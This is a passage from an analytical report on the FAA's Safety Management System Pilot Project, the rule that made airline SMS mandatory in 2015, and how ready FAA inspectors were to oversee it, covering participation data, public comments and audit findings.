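These figures are consistent with each other. In January 2012, the participants made up 80 percent of airlines. There were between 84 and 90 airlines that year, so passing 90 percent by June would have taken roughly four to ten more participants. The total number of airlines was also shrinking, partly through mergers, so 77 participants in 2014 were a larger share than 72 in 2012. The drop from 80 participants to 77 is harder to explain. The number of airlines outside the project rose from four to six, so at least one airline may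 have left the project, or a new one may have started flying and not joined.

The reports of 17 airlines with validated plans in January 2012 and only three at the final stage by June can both be correct. An airline finishes level one when its plan is validated, but reaches level four after it has carried out the plan.

The participation rate is a poor guide to how many airlines had a working SMS, because airlines counted as participants from the day they joined. In January 2012, 55 of the 72 participants did not yet have a validated plan. The FAA had received 24 plans in all, according to another passage in the final rule, which suggests that most participants had not submitted one. These airlines may have been working hard on their gap analyses.

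Some participants may not have started implementing an SMS. GAO reported that more than 90 percent of airlines were in the project, but also that most small air carriers had not begun to implement an SMS. If "small air carriers" meant small airlines, some of those that had not begun must have been participants, because there were too few airlines outside the project to account for them all. But GAO may have meant small charter operators, few of which had joined.

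GAO interviewed five repair stations that had signed up for the pilot project, and four had either stopped work on their SMS or never started. One complained that the FAA had not answered its questions or commented on its gap analysis. Airlines had closer contact with the FAA and knew a mandate was coming, so their dropout rate was probably lower. But the FAA reported on airlines in the same newsletter, and its airline counts could also have included inactive participants.

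By March 2014, seven years after the project began, three-quarters of the participating airlines were still at level one or two. GAO counts those two levels together, so the number of airlines without a validated plan is unknown. The ten airlines at level three had begun to analyse changes in advance but had not finished building their systems. Only the nine airlines at level four, about 11 percent of all US airlines, had a complete SMS by the project's standard.

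The nine level-four airlines were American, American Eagle, Compass, Delta, Hawaiian, Miami Air, PSA, United and US Airways. Four of these were among the largest airlines in the country, so the share of passengers flying with a level-four airline was much higher than 11 percent. But size alone did not determine which airlines reached level four. Miami Air was a small charter company, and two large participants in the project, Southwest Airlines and United Parcel Service, were not among the nine.

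Few airlines had reached level four, but the others had not necessarily failed, since most had joined after the FAA proposed its rule in November 2010. With about a year to plan and up to three more to carry out the plan, an airline that joined in 2011 would have finished in 2014 or 2015. By the end of level two, it could already collect reports, rate risks and follow up on fixes.

### The change in August 2014

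The project ended sooner than FAA officials had expected. In August 2014, five months before publishing the final rule, the agency replaced it with the SMS Voluntary Program. The new program used Part 5 as its standard instead of the circular, so airlines could start working to the new requirements before they became law.

Airlines could build on the work they had done under the Pilot Project. They could keep using its gap analysis tool, as long as they also checked the FAA's list of differences, or switch to a new tool based on Part 5. The guidance the FAA published with the rule kept much of the project's method, including the gap analysis, the implementation plan and a recommended series of levels.

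After the rule took effect in March 2015, airlines had to build an SMS, but the Voluntary Program continued for other operators. The FAA's web page on the current requirements, *Safety Management System (SMS)*, lists agricultural flying and helicopters carrying external loads among the operations that can still join.

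## What did airlines and the writers of the rule learn from it?

Airlines learned that they already dealt with many hazards but rarely recorded how, and that their departments often managed safety separately. The FAA learned roughly how long an airline takes to plan an SMS and how airlines of different sizes organise one. The agency used this experience mainly to defend and explain a rule it had already drafted. The project produced little evidence on whether airlines became safer, because the FAA had no way to measure that.

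### Writing down what people already knew

The most detailed account comes from Miami Air, the small charter company that reached level four by March 2014. Wittenmyer (2012), who helped with the work part-time as an assistant to the chief executive, describes it in *Small Airline, Big Changes*. The airline volunteered because its chief executive expected extensive help from the FAA, and it could use the government's reporting software for free.

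Miami Air's managers usually dealt with hazards promptly but rarely documented what they had done. They relied on what Wittenmyer calls "tribal knowledge". The same people had run the company for years, so somebody would remember how to handle a hazard if it came back, but that works only while those people stay. Under the SMS, the only new requirements for staff were that employees report safety concerns through the software and managers write down their risk assessments.

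Even so, the work took years. Miami Air's departments thought their answers to the gap analysis were acceptable, but their FAA mentor found that many were not and met with them frequently to go through the problems. In February 2011 the airline hired a full-time analyst to manage the project. Carrying out the plan was harder than writing it. Flight operations and maintenance each had their own manuals, procedures and safety programmes, and had seldom coordinated them. The airline had to revise manuals across the company so that everyone would identify, report and manage hazards in the same way. It bought software to keep the manuals consistent and took on two interns to convert them.

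US Airways went through a similar process with a larger workforce of 32,000. In a February press release, US Airways (2011) said that it had committed to the project in 2008 and that all its operating departments had reached level four, seven months ahead of its target. It built the system one department at a time, and each department started from the previous one's template. Paul Morell, its vice president for safety at the time, recalled in Airport Improvement's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) that the process looked complicated at first, but that the airline already met many of the requirements and mostly had to adapt and formalise its existing practices.

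Republic Airways joined in 2011 with six operating certificates, which it eventually merged into one. It used its SMS immediately in the merger. Where the certificates had different procedures, staff did a small risk assessment to choose between them, and they worked through 58 volumes of manuals this way. The FAA accepted Republic's SMS six years after the airline began work on it. Bradley Elstad, Republic's vice president for safety, said that many of the airline's procedures had always fitted the SMS framework, but nobody had documented them that way.

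Delta became the project's first participant in 2007. *Collective Efforts in Safety Management* (Crown, 2013), a slide presentation by the airline's SMS manager, lists the questions that the system made Delta ask repeatedly: what the next accident would be, why it thought so, what the data showed, and what the airline could do. Delta also planned to mentor the seven regional airlines that flew under its brand. Their safety directors already spoke by telephone every month and compared a common set of safety measures, as part of an alliance with roots in 2002.

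Each of these accounts has an obvious bias. One is a press release, another is a company's presentation about itself, and Miami Air's comes from the people who did the work. By 2024 Morell worked for ProDIGIQ, which sells SMS software, and Republic had been developing software with it since 2016. But airlines of very different sizes independently described the same weakness, and a company gains little by admitting that it rarely wrote down its safety decisions or that the FAA found its answers inadequate. These parts of the accounts are therefore fairly credible.

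How much the formal system added is less clear. If existing practices already met most of the requirements, some of the work may have improved paperwork without changing how anyone flew or repaired an aircraft. The best reason to think the system did more comes from Republic, where staff used written risk assessments to decide which procedures to keep.

### Why risk management was the hardest part

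For its 2014 report, GAO asked 20 participants in the FAA's SMS trials which of the four components was the hardest to put in place. Ten named safety risk management, more than chose any other component. They said the analysis took a lot of time, since a thorough one has to identify a wide range of risks and then determine which need action. Some worried that it would keep staff from their other duties. Several also found it hard to identify risks, especially those arising from changes in the industry.

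The other components gave airlines more to build on. A safety policy is mainly a document, and safety promotion extends training that airlines already provide. Safety assurance can draw on audits, employee reports and flight data. When pilots report a confusing checklist, the analyst starts with an actual problem. But when an airline plans a route it hasn't flown before, the analyst has to imagine what might go wrong and estimate how likely it is.

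Companies were also unsure when they had to do such an analysis. In their comments on the proposed rule, airlines, manufacturers and trade groups asked the FAA what would trigger safety risk management and what counted as a "system". The agency replied that a system is anything directly related to delivering air transport, including aircraft, crew training, dispatch, fuelling and maintenance, but not advertising or payroll, which still covers most of what an airline does. One participant told GAO it hoped not to have to document every hazard, because doing so did not necessarily improve safety.

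Most of the 20 participants were not airlines, so the interviews do not show that half of all airlines felt this way. Airlines progressed slowly towards level three, where they had to start analysing planned changes in advance. That is consistent with their feeling this way, but many had joined late, which could also explain the slow progress.

Participants also had little idea what their systems cost. Only five of the 20 had tried to work it out, and 14 described identifying and assessing costs as a challenge. They could list the kinds of expense, with 14 having trained employees, ten having bought computer systems and seven having hired people. But the spending was spread across departments, and some of it served other purposes too. One participant had not tried to work out how much of the cost of its computer systems to attribute to SMS, because they also supported other parts of its operations.

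### Did the airlines become safer?

Participants told GAO in 2012 that building an SMS had improved communication across their organisations and revealed gaps in areas such as internal auditing and training. They also reported fewer employee injuries, less damage to aircraft and lower insurance costs.

The first two benefits fit what Miami Air and the other airlines described. An airline can also observe them fairly directly, for example when a gap analysis shows that nobody audits a department. The claims about injuries, damage and insurance matter more, but the evidence for them is weak. GAO attributed them to "some airports and air carriers" without saying how many, which ones or how large the improvements were. It had interviewed officials at six airlines and ten airports, so airports alone may have reported some of these benefits.

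Even with figures, it would be hard to show that the SMS caused the improvements. GAO gave no baseline from before the participants started and no comparison with companies outside the project. Injuries might have fallen because of new equipment or a separate training campaign, and insurance premiums depend on the wider market as well as on the airline. The participants had also volunteered, so their managers probably cared more about safety than most and may have been making other improvements at the same time.

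Miami Air's reporting figures are ambiguous for a different reason. Wittenmyer writes that use of the reporting software grew consistently after 2009, and takes this as a sign that employees trusted the system. That is plausible, particularly as the airline trained everyone to use it each year, but a rise in reports can also mean that more things are going wrong. Even after the airline set up a reporting hotline, employees preferred to take their concerns to the safety director in person, so the software did not capture everything they noticed.

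Accident records could not settle the question either. By September 2012, the main US airlines had gone more than ten years without a passenger death, which left almost no room for visible improvement. The FAA needed some intermediate measure. Officials at the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, suggested to GAO that it could be how far an SMS influences management decisions, for example by causing an airline to move money or change its priorities. An FAA official told GAO that it could be the number of risks an airline had mitigated. The first idea seems better, since an airline could raise its count by listing many trivial risks.

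GAO recommended that the FAA start collecting data on such measures. The agency had formed a working group and planned to settle its metrics by October 2014, seven years after the Pilot Project began. Airlines joined at different times over several years, and the FAA missed a chance to record each one's injuries and aircraft damage when it joined and then compare early joiners with late ones. The comparison would have been imperfect because the most eager airlines probably joined first, but it would have been much better than asking participants afterwards whether they had benefited.

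The project therefore gives reasonable evidence that airlines could learn to run SMS processes, but very little evidence of how many injuries or accidents those processes prevented.

### How the project supported the rule

Part 5 set four main dates for airlines.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| March 9, 2015 | The rule takes effect. Companies applying for a new Part 121 certificate after this date must show that they have an SMS |
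| September 9, 2015 | Existing airlines must have submitted an implementation plan |
| March 9, 2016 | Each airline must have an approved plan |
| March 9, 2018 | Each airline must have an SMS acceptable to the FAA |

Pinnacle Airlines objected to having the FAA approve its SMS plan because airlines change constantly, and it did not want to wait for the FAA each time it altered the plan. The FAA kept the approval requirement for the plan to make sure that airlines built their systems on time. But it required only that the SMS itself be "acceptable", a looser standard, so that an airline could adjust its system as its operations changed.

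The FAA relied heavily on the project to defend the three-year limit. Several trade groups and the manufacturer Bombardier had argued that three years was too short, while Southwest, Omni Air, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions and the National Transportation Safety Board found the proposed timetable reasonable. The FAA answered that 24 airlines in the project had submitted plans, that they typically planned to have a full SMS within three years, and that no participant had asked for more time while developing its plan. It also cited foreign regulators' experience.

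These were planned times, and airlines often took longer. The FAA acknowledged that participants had reached different levels of implementation, but used their plans because every plan provided for a full SMS. Of the airlines described above, US Airways finished in about three years or less. Miami Air began in 2009 and in October 2012 still had to demonstrate that its system worked. Republic took six years, although it was merging certificates at the same time and had no legal deadline for most of that period.

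The plans were also not fully independent evidence. The industry committee recommended a three-year limit in March 2010, and the FAA proposed one that November. An airline that wrote its plan later could have copied the timetable it expected to face.

The comparison is also difficult because the rule's three years included the time for writing the plan and getting it approved. Bombardier, FedEx and a safety group from Alaska asked the FAA to exclude this time, but the agency refused. An airline that received approval on the last permitted day would have only two years left to finish. The FAA does not say whether participants had counted their three years from the day they joined or from the day they had a validated plan. If they counted from validation, the rule allowed about a year less than the plans the agency cited in its defence.

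The FAA used both comments and project data to set the deadlines for submitting and approving the plan. It had proposed that airlines submit a plan within six months, and trade groups asked for between nine and 18. Some also complained that the agency had set no time limit for its own review. The final rule kept the six-month deadline for submission and added a 12-month limit for approval. In support, the FAA cited the 17 plans it had validated by January 2012, which had taken about a year on average from start to approval.

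That average supports the 12-month limit better than the six-month one, because it combines the airline's work with the FAA's review. It may also be too low, because it covers only airlines that had finished. Another 55 participants did not yet have a validated plan. Many of them had joined recently, but the average would leave out any that were stuck. This probably mattered less by 2015, since most airlines had prepared for several more years.

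### One rule for large and small airlines

The project may have mattered most in the argument over small airlines. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small companies within the federal government, considered the proposal too costly for them. It suggested a much narrower rule, limited to managing incidents, notifying the FAA of them and making strategic decisions. The FAA refused because this would have removed most of the SMS. It argued that a small airline could meet the full requirements in a simple way, and used the project to show how.

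Large participants typically built their SMS around their existing divisions. In each division, a committee chaired by a senior manager, usually a senior vice president, reviewed safety. A working group of safety and quality staff did the daily work and advised the committee. Most large airlines also had a company-wide committee, which included the chief executive or other top managers, to handle problems that involved several divisions.

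Medium-sized airlines made decisions in much the same way, but their director of safety did more of the supporting work. The structure often resembled the internal evaluation programmes that most airlines already had. For small airlines, the FAA suggested committees that meet only when needed, perhaps supported only by the director of safety. Line employees could do audits alongside their normal jobs.

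The FAA said it based all these examples on what participants had done, but the one for small airlines reads more like a forecast. It describes what such a company "might" do, and elsewhere in the rule the FAA concedes that many participants were not small. The FAA reasoned that if large airlines could build an SMS from the ground up in three years, small ones would not need longer because their systems would be simpler. It overlooked how few people a small airline can spare. Miami Air needed a full-time analyst and temporary help as well as its director of safety, at least while it was building the system.

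Small airlines also depended on the free software. In October 2011 the FAA announced a cut in the software's funding, and Miami Air's chief executive joined a letter-writing campaign to save it. The agency kept funding it, but with fewer staff. When the FAA issued the final rule, it assumed that the 31 airlines without an Aviation Safety Action Program would use the software for their employee reports, and it estimated that maintaining the software would cost no more than $2.6 million a year.

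The FAA also used a survey of participants to estimate that materials for the documentation would cost a small airline $24,000 over three years and a large one $337,500, not counting labour. These figures were probably rough, since most of the participants GAO interviewed had never assessed their costs.

### No exemption, but less paperwork

Airlines in the project still had to comply with Part 5 in full, because the FAA had validated their work against its earlier guidance. Exempting them would have left two standards, one for volunteers and another for everyone else. The agency also gave no automatic credit for private audit schemes, such as the operational safety audit run by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, because it had never reviewed or accepted them and they might lack some elements of an SMS.

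The abridged gap analysis was a compromise that covered only the differences between the two standards. Neither side would have learned much from repeating the full analysis, and the shorter version let volunteers build on their earlier work without exempting them from any requirement.

Starting early did not necessarily bring quick approval. Delta, which had asked for credit, was at level four in March 2014, but IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice* dates the FAA's validation of Delta's SMS to 2017, presumably under Part 5. It also counts Delta among the first airlines to be validated, so the wait may have had more to do with the FAA's schedule than with any gaps at Delta.

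### What changed because of public comments

Other changes to the rule came from the usual comment process. The FAA received 69 submissions on its proposal and made several modest revisions.

| Subject | Proposal, 2010 | Final rule, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "hazard" | Broad enough to suggest workplace safety or environmental protection | A condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an aircraft accident |
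| Activities covered | Not clearly limited to aviation | Aviation activities under the airline's operating certificate |
| Managers running the SMS | One management representative | As many managers as the airline needs |
| Monitoring | "Continuous" and "periodic" | Both words removed, because different systems need different monitoring |

The definition of "hazard" drew 13 comments. Twelve asked the FAA to limit it to aviation operations, and some commenters worried that they would have to track every conceivable danger. The University of Southern California instead wanted the definition to include areas such as finance, staffing and information technology, presumably because problems there can eventually affect flights. The FAA sided with the majority, citing the limits of its legal authority.

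The narrower definition excludes some of what participants had valued. US Airways described its SMS as protecting employees as well as passengers, and participants had told GAO that they had fewer workplace injuries. The federal definition of an aircraft accident covers only events from when the first person boards intending to fly until everyone has left the aircraft, so it excludes a mechanic's fall from a ladder in an empty hangar. An airline may include such hazards in its SMS, but the FAA does not oversee that part of it.

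Southwest, the Regional Airline Association and two unions asked for the rule to forbid airlines from punishing employees over what they report. The FAA declined, requiring a confidential reporting system but leaving airlines free to discipline unacceptable behaviour, such as wilfully ignoring procedures. Miami Air had made a similar distinction in its own training, telling staff that it would accept an honest mistake but never a wilful violation.

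The agency also declined to require an SMS at an airline's contractors. Airlines often pass their own obligations on to suppliers, so companies disagreed about whether the rule would affect contractors anyway. Based on its experience, Delta expected little effect because it already assessed contractors through its safety assurance process. Under the final rule, an airline may get safety data from contractors, but hiring a contractor does not relieve the airline of its own responsibilities.

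Like Delta, Southwest and United Parcel Service took part in the project and commented on the proposal, so some of what the FAA attributes to public comments may have begun as lessons from the project. The change to the definition of "hazard" is less likely to have begun that way, because manufacturers and trade groups also asked for it and their objection was largely about the FAA's authority.

### Protecting what airlines write down

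An SMS depends on written records, which can be used against the company that keeps them. An airport representative gave GAO the example of a hole in airport pavement, which federal rules allow to be up to three inches deep. An employee might report a shallower hole through the SMS, and the airport might postpone the repair because the hole is legal and unlikely to trouble a large aircraft. If the hole later contributed to an accident involving a small private aircraft, the records would be evidence that the airport knew about it. Airlines face the same problem whenever they identify a risk and decide to accept it.

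Congress dealt with part of this problem in February 2012, in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act. Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the 2012 law limits the FAA's disclosure of reports and data that a company submits voluntarily, if the company produced or collected them to develop and run an SMS. For example, a newspaper or competitor could not use a Freedom of Information request to obtain hazard reports that an airline had chosen to share with the FAA.

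In the final rule, the FAA set out several limits:

- The law does not protect records that an airline must keep to show compliance with other regulations, such as crew training or maintenance records.
- It restricts only the FAA. If the airline gives the same information to another government body, that body does not have to withhold it.
- It does not necessarily keep documents out of a civil lawsuit. The airline would have to ask the court for protection.

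The law also does not stop the FAA from punishing a violation it finds in an airline's data. The agency encouraged airlines to report such violations through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program and said it would use its discretion when enforcing Part 5.

Many companies wanted more protection for their data. In the 2014 interviews, 16 of the 20 participants described sharing and protecting data as a challenge, and eight wanted protection from disclosure in lawsuits. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, opposed going beyond existing freedom of information protections because this could make evidence harder to obtain in litigation. Employees and airlines may report less if what they report can be used in court, but an injured passenger has a strong interest in learning whether the airline knew about a danger and accepted it.

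The protection applies to voluntary submissions, so making SMS mandatory might undermine it. The FAA reduced this problem in the final rule by requiring airlines to submit only an implementation plan and letting them keep their hazard reports and risk assessments to themselves. The main airline trade association supported this approach but did not consider it sufficient protection.

State freedom of information laws may also allow the public to obtain safety information that airlines share with airports, because state or local governments own most of the airports that serve airlines. The FAA recommends that when an airline employee notices a hazard on a runway or taxiway, the airline should tell the airport, so that both can assess it. But airline officials told GAO in 2012 that they might share less safety information with airports because of these laws.

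## How prepared were FAA inspectors when the rule arrived?

Most FAA inspectors had taken an introductory SMS course by January 2015, and some had worked with an airline that was building an SMS. Far fewer had overseen an airline that had finished one. The FAA published instructions for approving airlines' plans on the same day as the rule, but it was still designing further training on how to judge whether an SMS met Part 5.

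An inspector could have some of this preparation without the rest. The inspector for the invented airline that rewrote its confusing data-loading checklist would learn from an introductory course what a hazard is and why the airline scores severity and likelihood separately. Practice with real risk assessments would help the inspector notice if the airline had lowered a likelihood score without good evidence. Written guidance would help the inspector decide whether that was serious enough to reject the SMS, and would make an inspector in another city more likely to decide the same way.

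### An agency that had not counted its skills

By the summer of 2012, more than 90 percent of airlines had joined the Pilot Project, but the FAA had never formally assessed which skills its own staff lacked for overseeing safety management systems (SMS). FAA officials told GAO that SMS would require skills the agency's employees did not have, and that training existing staff might not fill every gap. The FAA's implementation plan recommended that each branch analyse its staffing needs, but none had.

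Officials in the Aviation Safety Organization, the branch that includes airline inspectors, said they would need more people who could search data for hazards and more training for current staff. The airports branch had already limited its SMS-based oversight to the largest airports because it had too few staff. It had permission to hire 26 more people, but most of the hiring was on hold until the next budget.

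GAO was mainly auditing the FAA's own use of SMS, so some of the missing skills, such as complex modelling, mattered more for engineers than for inspectors. But outside experts also doubted that the FAA had enough inspectors to oversee each airline's system. No FAA branch required employees' performance plans to include SMS tasks, so the agency had no consistent way to tell who was doing this work well.

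The inspectors' job was also harder because the FAA had no measures of how an SMS affected safety, so it could not compare airlines' methods with their results or tell inspectors which systems worked best.

### How many inspectors had taken the course?

GAO reported in its 2014 audit that over 2,700 of about 3,900 Flight Standards inspectors had completed initial SMS training by November 2013, before the requirement existed. Flight Standards, which oversees airlines, was also ahead of other parts of the agency. The airports branch had given its inspectors three days of basic instruction in 2008, and the branch that oversees manufacturers was still planning to review the Flight Standards course to see what its own staff needed.

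The total does not show what share of airline inspectors had taken the course. A Flight Standards official explained that some inspectors did not have to take it because their duties might not include overseeing airlines. For its 2013 audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General sent a questionnaire to all 893 inspectors and analysts who worked on Part 121 airlines at 26 of 39 field offices, which suggests a total of perhaps 1,300 across all 39. All of these people could have been among the 2,700 trained inspectors, but most of them could instead have been among the roughly 1,200 who were untrained. The FAA probably trained its airline inspectors first, since they would need the course soonest.

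GAO interviewed 20 companies in the FAA's SMS trials, and 17 described uncertainty about the FAA's oversight plans as a challenge, including 12 that called it a great or very great one. Nine doubted that inspectors would be ready, mainly because of a lack of training, and three trade groups agreed. The 20 companies were not a statistical sample, and their uncertainty was partly due to the FAA not having told them what it intended to do. The complaint about training was more specific, but the nine companies that made it may not have known how many inspectors had taken the course.

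Six of the 20 participants worried that inspectors would interpret the same requirement differently. They included small companies and companies with certificates overseen by different FAA offices. One company held certificates for facilities in several FAA districts and feared that each district would interpret the SMS rules differently. Inconsistent interpretation was an old problem at the FAA. A joint committee of government and industry had made six recommendations for addressing it, and in July 2013 the FAA produced a preliminary plan for carrying them out but gave no date for a detailed plan. As a partial remedy, two participants suggested letting company staff attend the same SMS courses as FAA personnel.

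### Practice depended on the airline

Unlike classroom training, the Pilot Project let inspectors ask questions and make mistakes while watching an airline build an SMS, before any airline was legally required to have one. The FAA said in the final rule that many local teams already knew airlines' implementation plans from the project.

But the agency's figures came from January 2012, when about three-quarters of local teams had no submitted plan from their own airline yet, although some had probably seen drafts. More teams had seen a plan by 2015, since at least the 19 airlines that were at levels three and four in March 2014 had validated plans.

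Reviewing a plan is also easier than reviewing a finished SMS, which requires an inspector to decide whether the airline finds its hazards and whether its controls work. Because only nine airlines were at level four in March 2014, most local teams had not yet overseen a complete SMS at their own airline. Some of the nine were very large and had more inspectors, so the share of inspectors with this experience was probably higher than the share of airlines at level four.

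The FAA's more advanced training also favoured large airlines. According to GAO, the agency used the voluntary phase to give theoretical and practical SMS training to team representatives and inspectors who oversaw the largest carriers. This was a sensible place to start because those airlines carry the most passengers. But an inspector overseeing a small charter company that joined in 2012 and then stalled might have had only the introductory course and an unfinished gap analysis to learn from. The FAA could not speed up such a company's progress, because airlines in a voluntary project set their own pace.

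Inspectors had learned to coach airlines through an SMS, but they had not been able to practise enforcement. If an inspector in the Pilot Project told an airline that its work was not good enough to validate, the airline faced no penalty. Under Part 5, an airline without an acceptable plan by the deadline would be breaking the law, and inspectors would also have to decide when to enforce the requirement.

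### A database that inspectors could not use

Inspectors learn about an airline by working with it, but to judge whether it has missed an important hazard, they also need to know what other airlines have found. The FAA was developing a database that could help, but the agency denied its inspectors access to the most useful part.

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) began in 2007, the same year as the Pilot Project. It combines public records with confidential information from airlines, including employee reports and data from aircraft recorders. By January 2013, it had 44 member airlines and held more than 136,000 employee reports, along with recorder data from over nine million flights. The MITRE Corporation, which runs a research centre for the FAA, manages the data. Airlines remove anything that identifies the company or crew before submitting their data,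 and a board of government, airline, manufacturer and labour representatives oversees its use.

In one study, analysts examined a rise in false or unnecessary terrain warnings in cockpits over Northern California. They later used the findings to identify other parts of the country with frequent warnings. An inspector whose airline was about to start flying to one of those places would have had good reason to ask how the airline had prepared its pilots. But most inspectors never saw the results of such studies. The FAA shared them only in limited-distribution reports and in general discussions at the twice-yearly InfoShare meetings. Inspectors did not have to attend, and the FAA did not hand out copies of the slides.

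The DOT Office of Inspector General described what inspectors could and could not see.

| Information | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|
| Their own airline's voluntary safety data | Available at some airlines, which chose to show it to them |
| Confidential data from all airlines | None for most inspectors. A few joined approved studies under strict non-disclosure rules |
| National trends drawn from the confidential data | No regular access |
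| Public records in ASIAS | Open to them, but most could get the same data from other FAA databases |

Only about 70 FAA accounts gave access to the confidential data. Most belonged to members of a national accident-prevention team, the system's managers and its board.

The FAA imposed this restriction because airlines and their employees supplied the data voluntarily. Officials told the auditors that they had never intended to use it to police airlines. If inspectors could search the reports for violations, pilots might stop filing them and airlines might leave the system. The earlier suspension of employee reporting programmes at four large airlines had shown that this risk was real.

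Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold individual reports than to withhold national trends. An inspector can learn that a certain aircraft type often makes unstable landing approaches without learning which airline or pilot was involved. The FAA seems to have accepted this, because in 2009 it promised to find a way to give field inspectors trends from employee reports by December 2010. It later moved the date to December 2015 to connect the trends to a new inspection system, which was itself two years late. The FAA office responsible for spotting national safety trends could not see the confidential data either, and its officials told the auditors they could not do their job effectively without it.

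The auditors sent a questionnaire to 893 people, and 475 replied. About 37 percent of those who replied had no knowledge of ASIAS. Of the 292 who knew something about it, 216 said that access to national trends would improve oversight. That is 74 percent of those who knew about ASIAS and about 45 percent of everyone who replied. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The inspectors wanted to know what problems similar airlines and fleets were having so that they could concentrate inspections on the areas of highest risk.

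National trends would have given inspectors something to compare an airline's work with, although they would not have taught inspectors how to review an SMS. For example, if unstable approaches were common in a certain aircraft type, and an airline flying that type had no such hazard in its records, an inspector could ask whether the airline had solved the problem or its SMS had failed to find it. Without the trends, inspectors had to rely more on personal experience and the airline's own data to find what the airline had missed.

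The trends would also have had gaps, because ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41 percent of Part 121 operations, and none for some types of aircraft that together made hundreds of thousands of flights a year. The FAA agreed with all of the auditors' recommendations and promised to identify useful trends for inspectors by the end of September 2014. In June 2013 it had begun sending airline inspectors a summary of the main national risks and what the industry was doing about them.

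### Finishing the rule before planning the oversight

In its March 2010 report, the industry committee that the FAA had set up in 2009 advised the agency to have enough planning, guidance and workforce training in place "prior to SMS implementation". It also advised the FAA to consider how ready it was to oversee each part of the industry when deciding which parts to regulate first.

FAA officials told GAO that they planned to finish the SMS rules before dealing with oversight. In June 2014, the FAA expected to publish the airline rule in September, but Flight Standards had not established guidance for inspectors on overseeing an airline's SMS or updated its training to include such guidance.

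The FAA had published a draft order on SMS along with the proposed rule. Boeing, GE, several trade groups and others asked the agency to withdraw the draft and write something simpler. They thought it was too prescriptive and required much more than the proposed rule did, and some found it too academic. After that, the FAA had some reason to wait for the final rule, because inspectors have to judge an SMS against the final text and might have learned requirements from draft-based guidance that were later dropped.

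The final rule differed little from the 2010 proposal. The FAA could have revised the draft order after the comment period closed in March 2011, tested it on airlines in the Pilot Project during the long delay in rulemaking, and corrected a few passages when the rule was final. Instead, its inspectors worked with dozens of airlines for several years without settled instructions on how to oversee an SMS.

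GAO warned that inspectors might need those instructions soon after the rule came out, because airlines in the project might ask for help adapting their systems to it. GAO recommended that the FAA develop an oversight plan, with guidance and training for the relevant inspectors, by the time it published each SMS rule.

Airlines had three years to finish their systems, so the FAA's approach was less risky than it would have been under a rule that took effect all at once. The agency needed guidance on the airlines' plans almost immediately but had longer to prepare inspectors to judge a complete SMS.

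### What came with the rule

When the FAA published the rule on January 8, 2015, it responded to concerns about its readiness. JetBlue, Omni Air and several trade groups had said that inspectors needed proper training and guidance. Omni Air and the manufacturer Hawker Beechcraft also doubted that the agency could handle a rush of plans near the deadline.

The FAA replied that it had developed clear and comprehensive guidance and would give it to inspectors before the rule took effect on March 9. Experts at its SMS Program Office would help the field offices. Training for airline inspectors was under way and covered the "principles and precepts" of SMS, which sounds like introductory material. The FAA said it was still designing more training to help inspectors assess whether an SMS complied with Part 5.

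For inspectors' first task, reviewing airlines' implementation plans, the FAA provided the guidance it had promised. It issued Notice 8900.281 on the same day as the rule. The notice told local teams to check that each plan arrived on time, covered every operation that directly affects aviation safety, and set out a realistic way to comply with each requirement by March 2018. Teams were also to look at drafts periodically and give informal comments, so that an airline could correct problems before submitting its plan.

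Inspectors could get help from the Program Office's support team throughout the three years, and most regional offices had someone who kept up with SMS. When the Program Office reviewed a plan before local approval, its staff checked that the airline had named a suitable accountable executive, assigned enough people to the work, and left time for the local team to confirm that the finished system complied.

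This central review was probably the FAA's best protection against inconsistent decisions, because one office would see every plan. But it could have caused a bottleneck. If all 80 or so airlines had submitted their plans on the last permitted day, the Program Office would have had to review about three a week to finish in the 26 weeks before the approval deadline, and the local teams would have needed part of that time too. The FAA encouraged teams to involve the office early, and the many airlines with validated plans could submit shorter documents.

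The FAA was more worried about the workload at the end of the three years, when local teams would still have to carry out all their normal inspections. In the notice, the agency warned them that it would be unrealistic to plan to evaluate every part of an SMS in the last month. It also told them to be careful about approving changes that moved all of an airline's completion dates to the end of the period. By approving a revised plan, a manager implied that the team would have enough people to evaluate the work on time.

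The notice gives much less guidance on the evaluation itself. The FAA told teams to compare each relevant process, in areas such as flight operations, maintenance and cabin service, with the requirements of Part 5. It also listed optional sets of inspection questions on each of the four SMS components. These questions belonged to ATOS, the oversight system that the FAA was about to replace with the delayed new one. Inspectors would therefore have to learn a new way of planning and recording their inspections at about the same time as they began to enforce the SMS rule.

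Airlines that disagreed with their inspectors could use channels that already existed. FedEx had asked for a way to take disputes to a higher level within the FAA. The agency said that it would consider creating one, and that airlines could use an existing appeals process in the meantime. For disputes about a plan, the notice directs teams to the normal chain of authority through the regional and national offices.

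GAO eventually marked its 2014 recommendation "Closed – Implemented", citing the training at the largest airlines' offices, courses at the FAA's academy, and the guidance that the agency gave inspectors shortly after it issued the rule. This is good evidence that the FAA provided training and guidance, but GAO did not report how many inspectors had learned to assess a complete SMS or whether they could do it well. The FAA still had up to three years to teach the rest before airlines had to finish their systems, though federal auditors later found weaknesses in how inspectors oversaw SMS at Southwest and American.

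## What happened once the rule was in force?

According to the FAA, every airline flying in March 2018 met the deadline for having an SMS. Federal auditors later examined how the agency oversaw two of the largest, Southwest and American, and found that inspectors often accepted the airlines' explanations and risk ratings without checking them. An airline could therefore meet the deadline, and even have a working SMS, without good FAA oversight.

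### All 72 airlines met the deadline

The FAA stated in a later filing with the White House budget office that all 72 Part 121 carriers had met the final deadline of March 9, 2018. To accept an SMS, the agency had to find that it contained all four components, functioned in the airline's operations and complied with Part 5. The FAA had counted 90 airlines when it wrote the rule, so the full compliance it reported covers only those still in business.

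There appears to be no public count of how many airlines met the earlier deadline of March 9, 2016, for having an approved plan. In June 2018, the FAA said in *Agency Requests for Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection(s)* (2018) that airlines had finished submitting plans, but it did not say how many it had approved. The notice also gives March 2018 as the date for submitting plans, although the rule had set September 2015. All 72 airlines presumably had an approved plan before the FAA accepted their systems, but some approvals could have come after the deadline.

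### Did the volunteers finish first?

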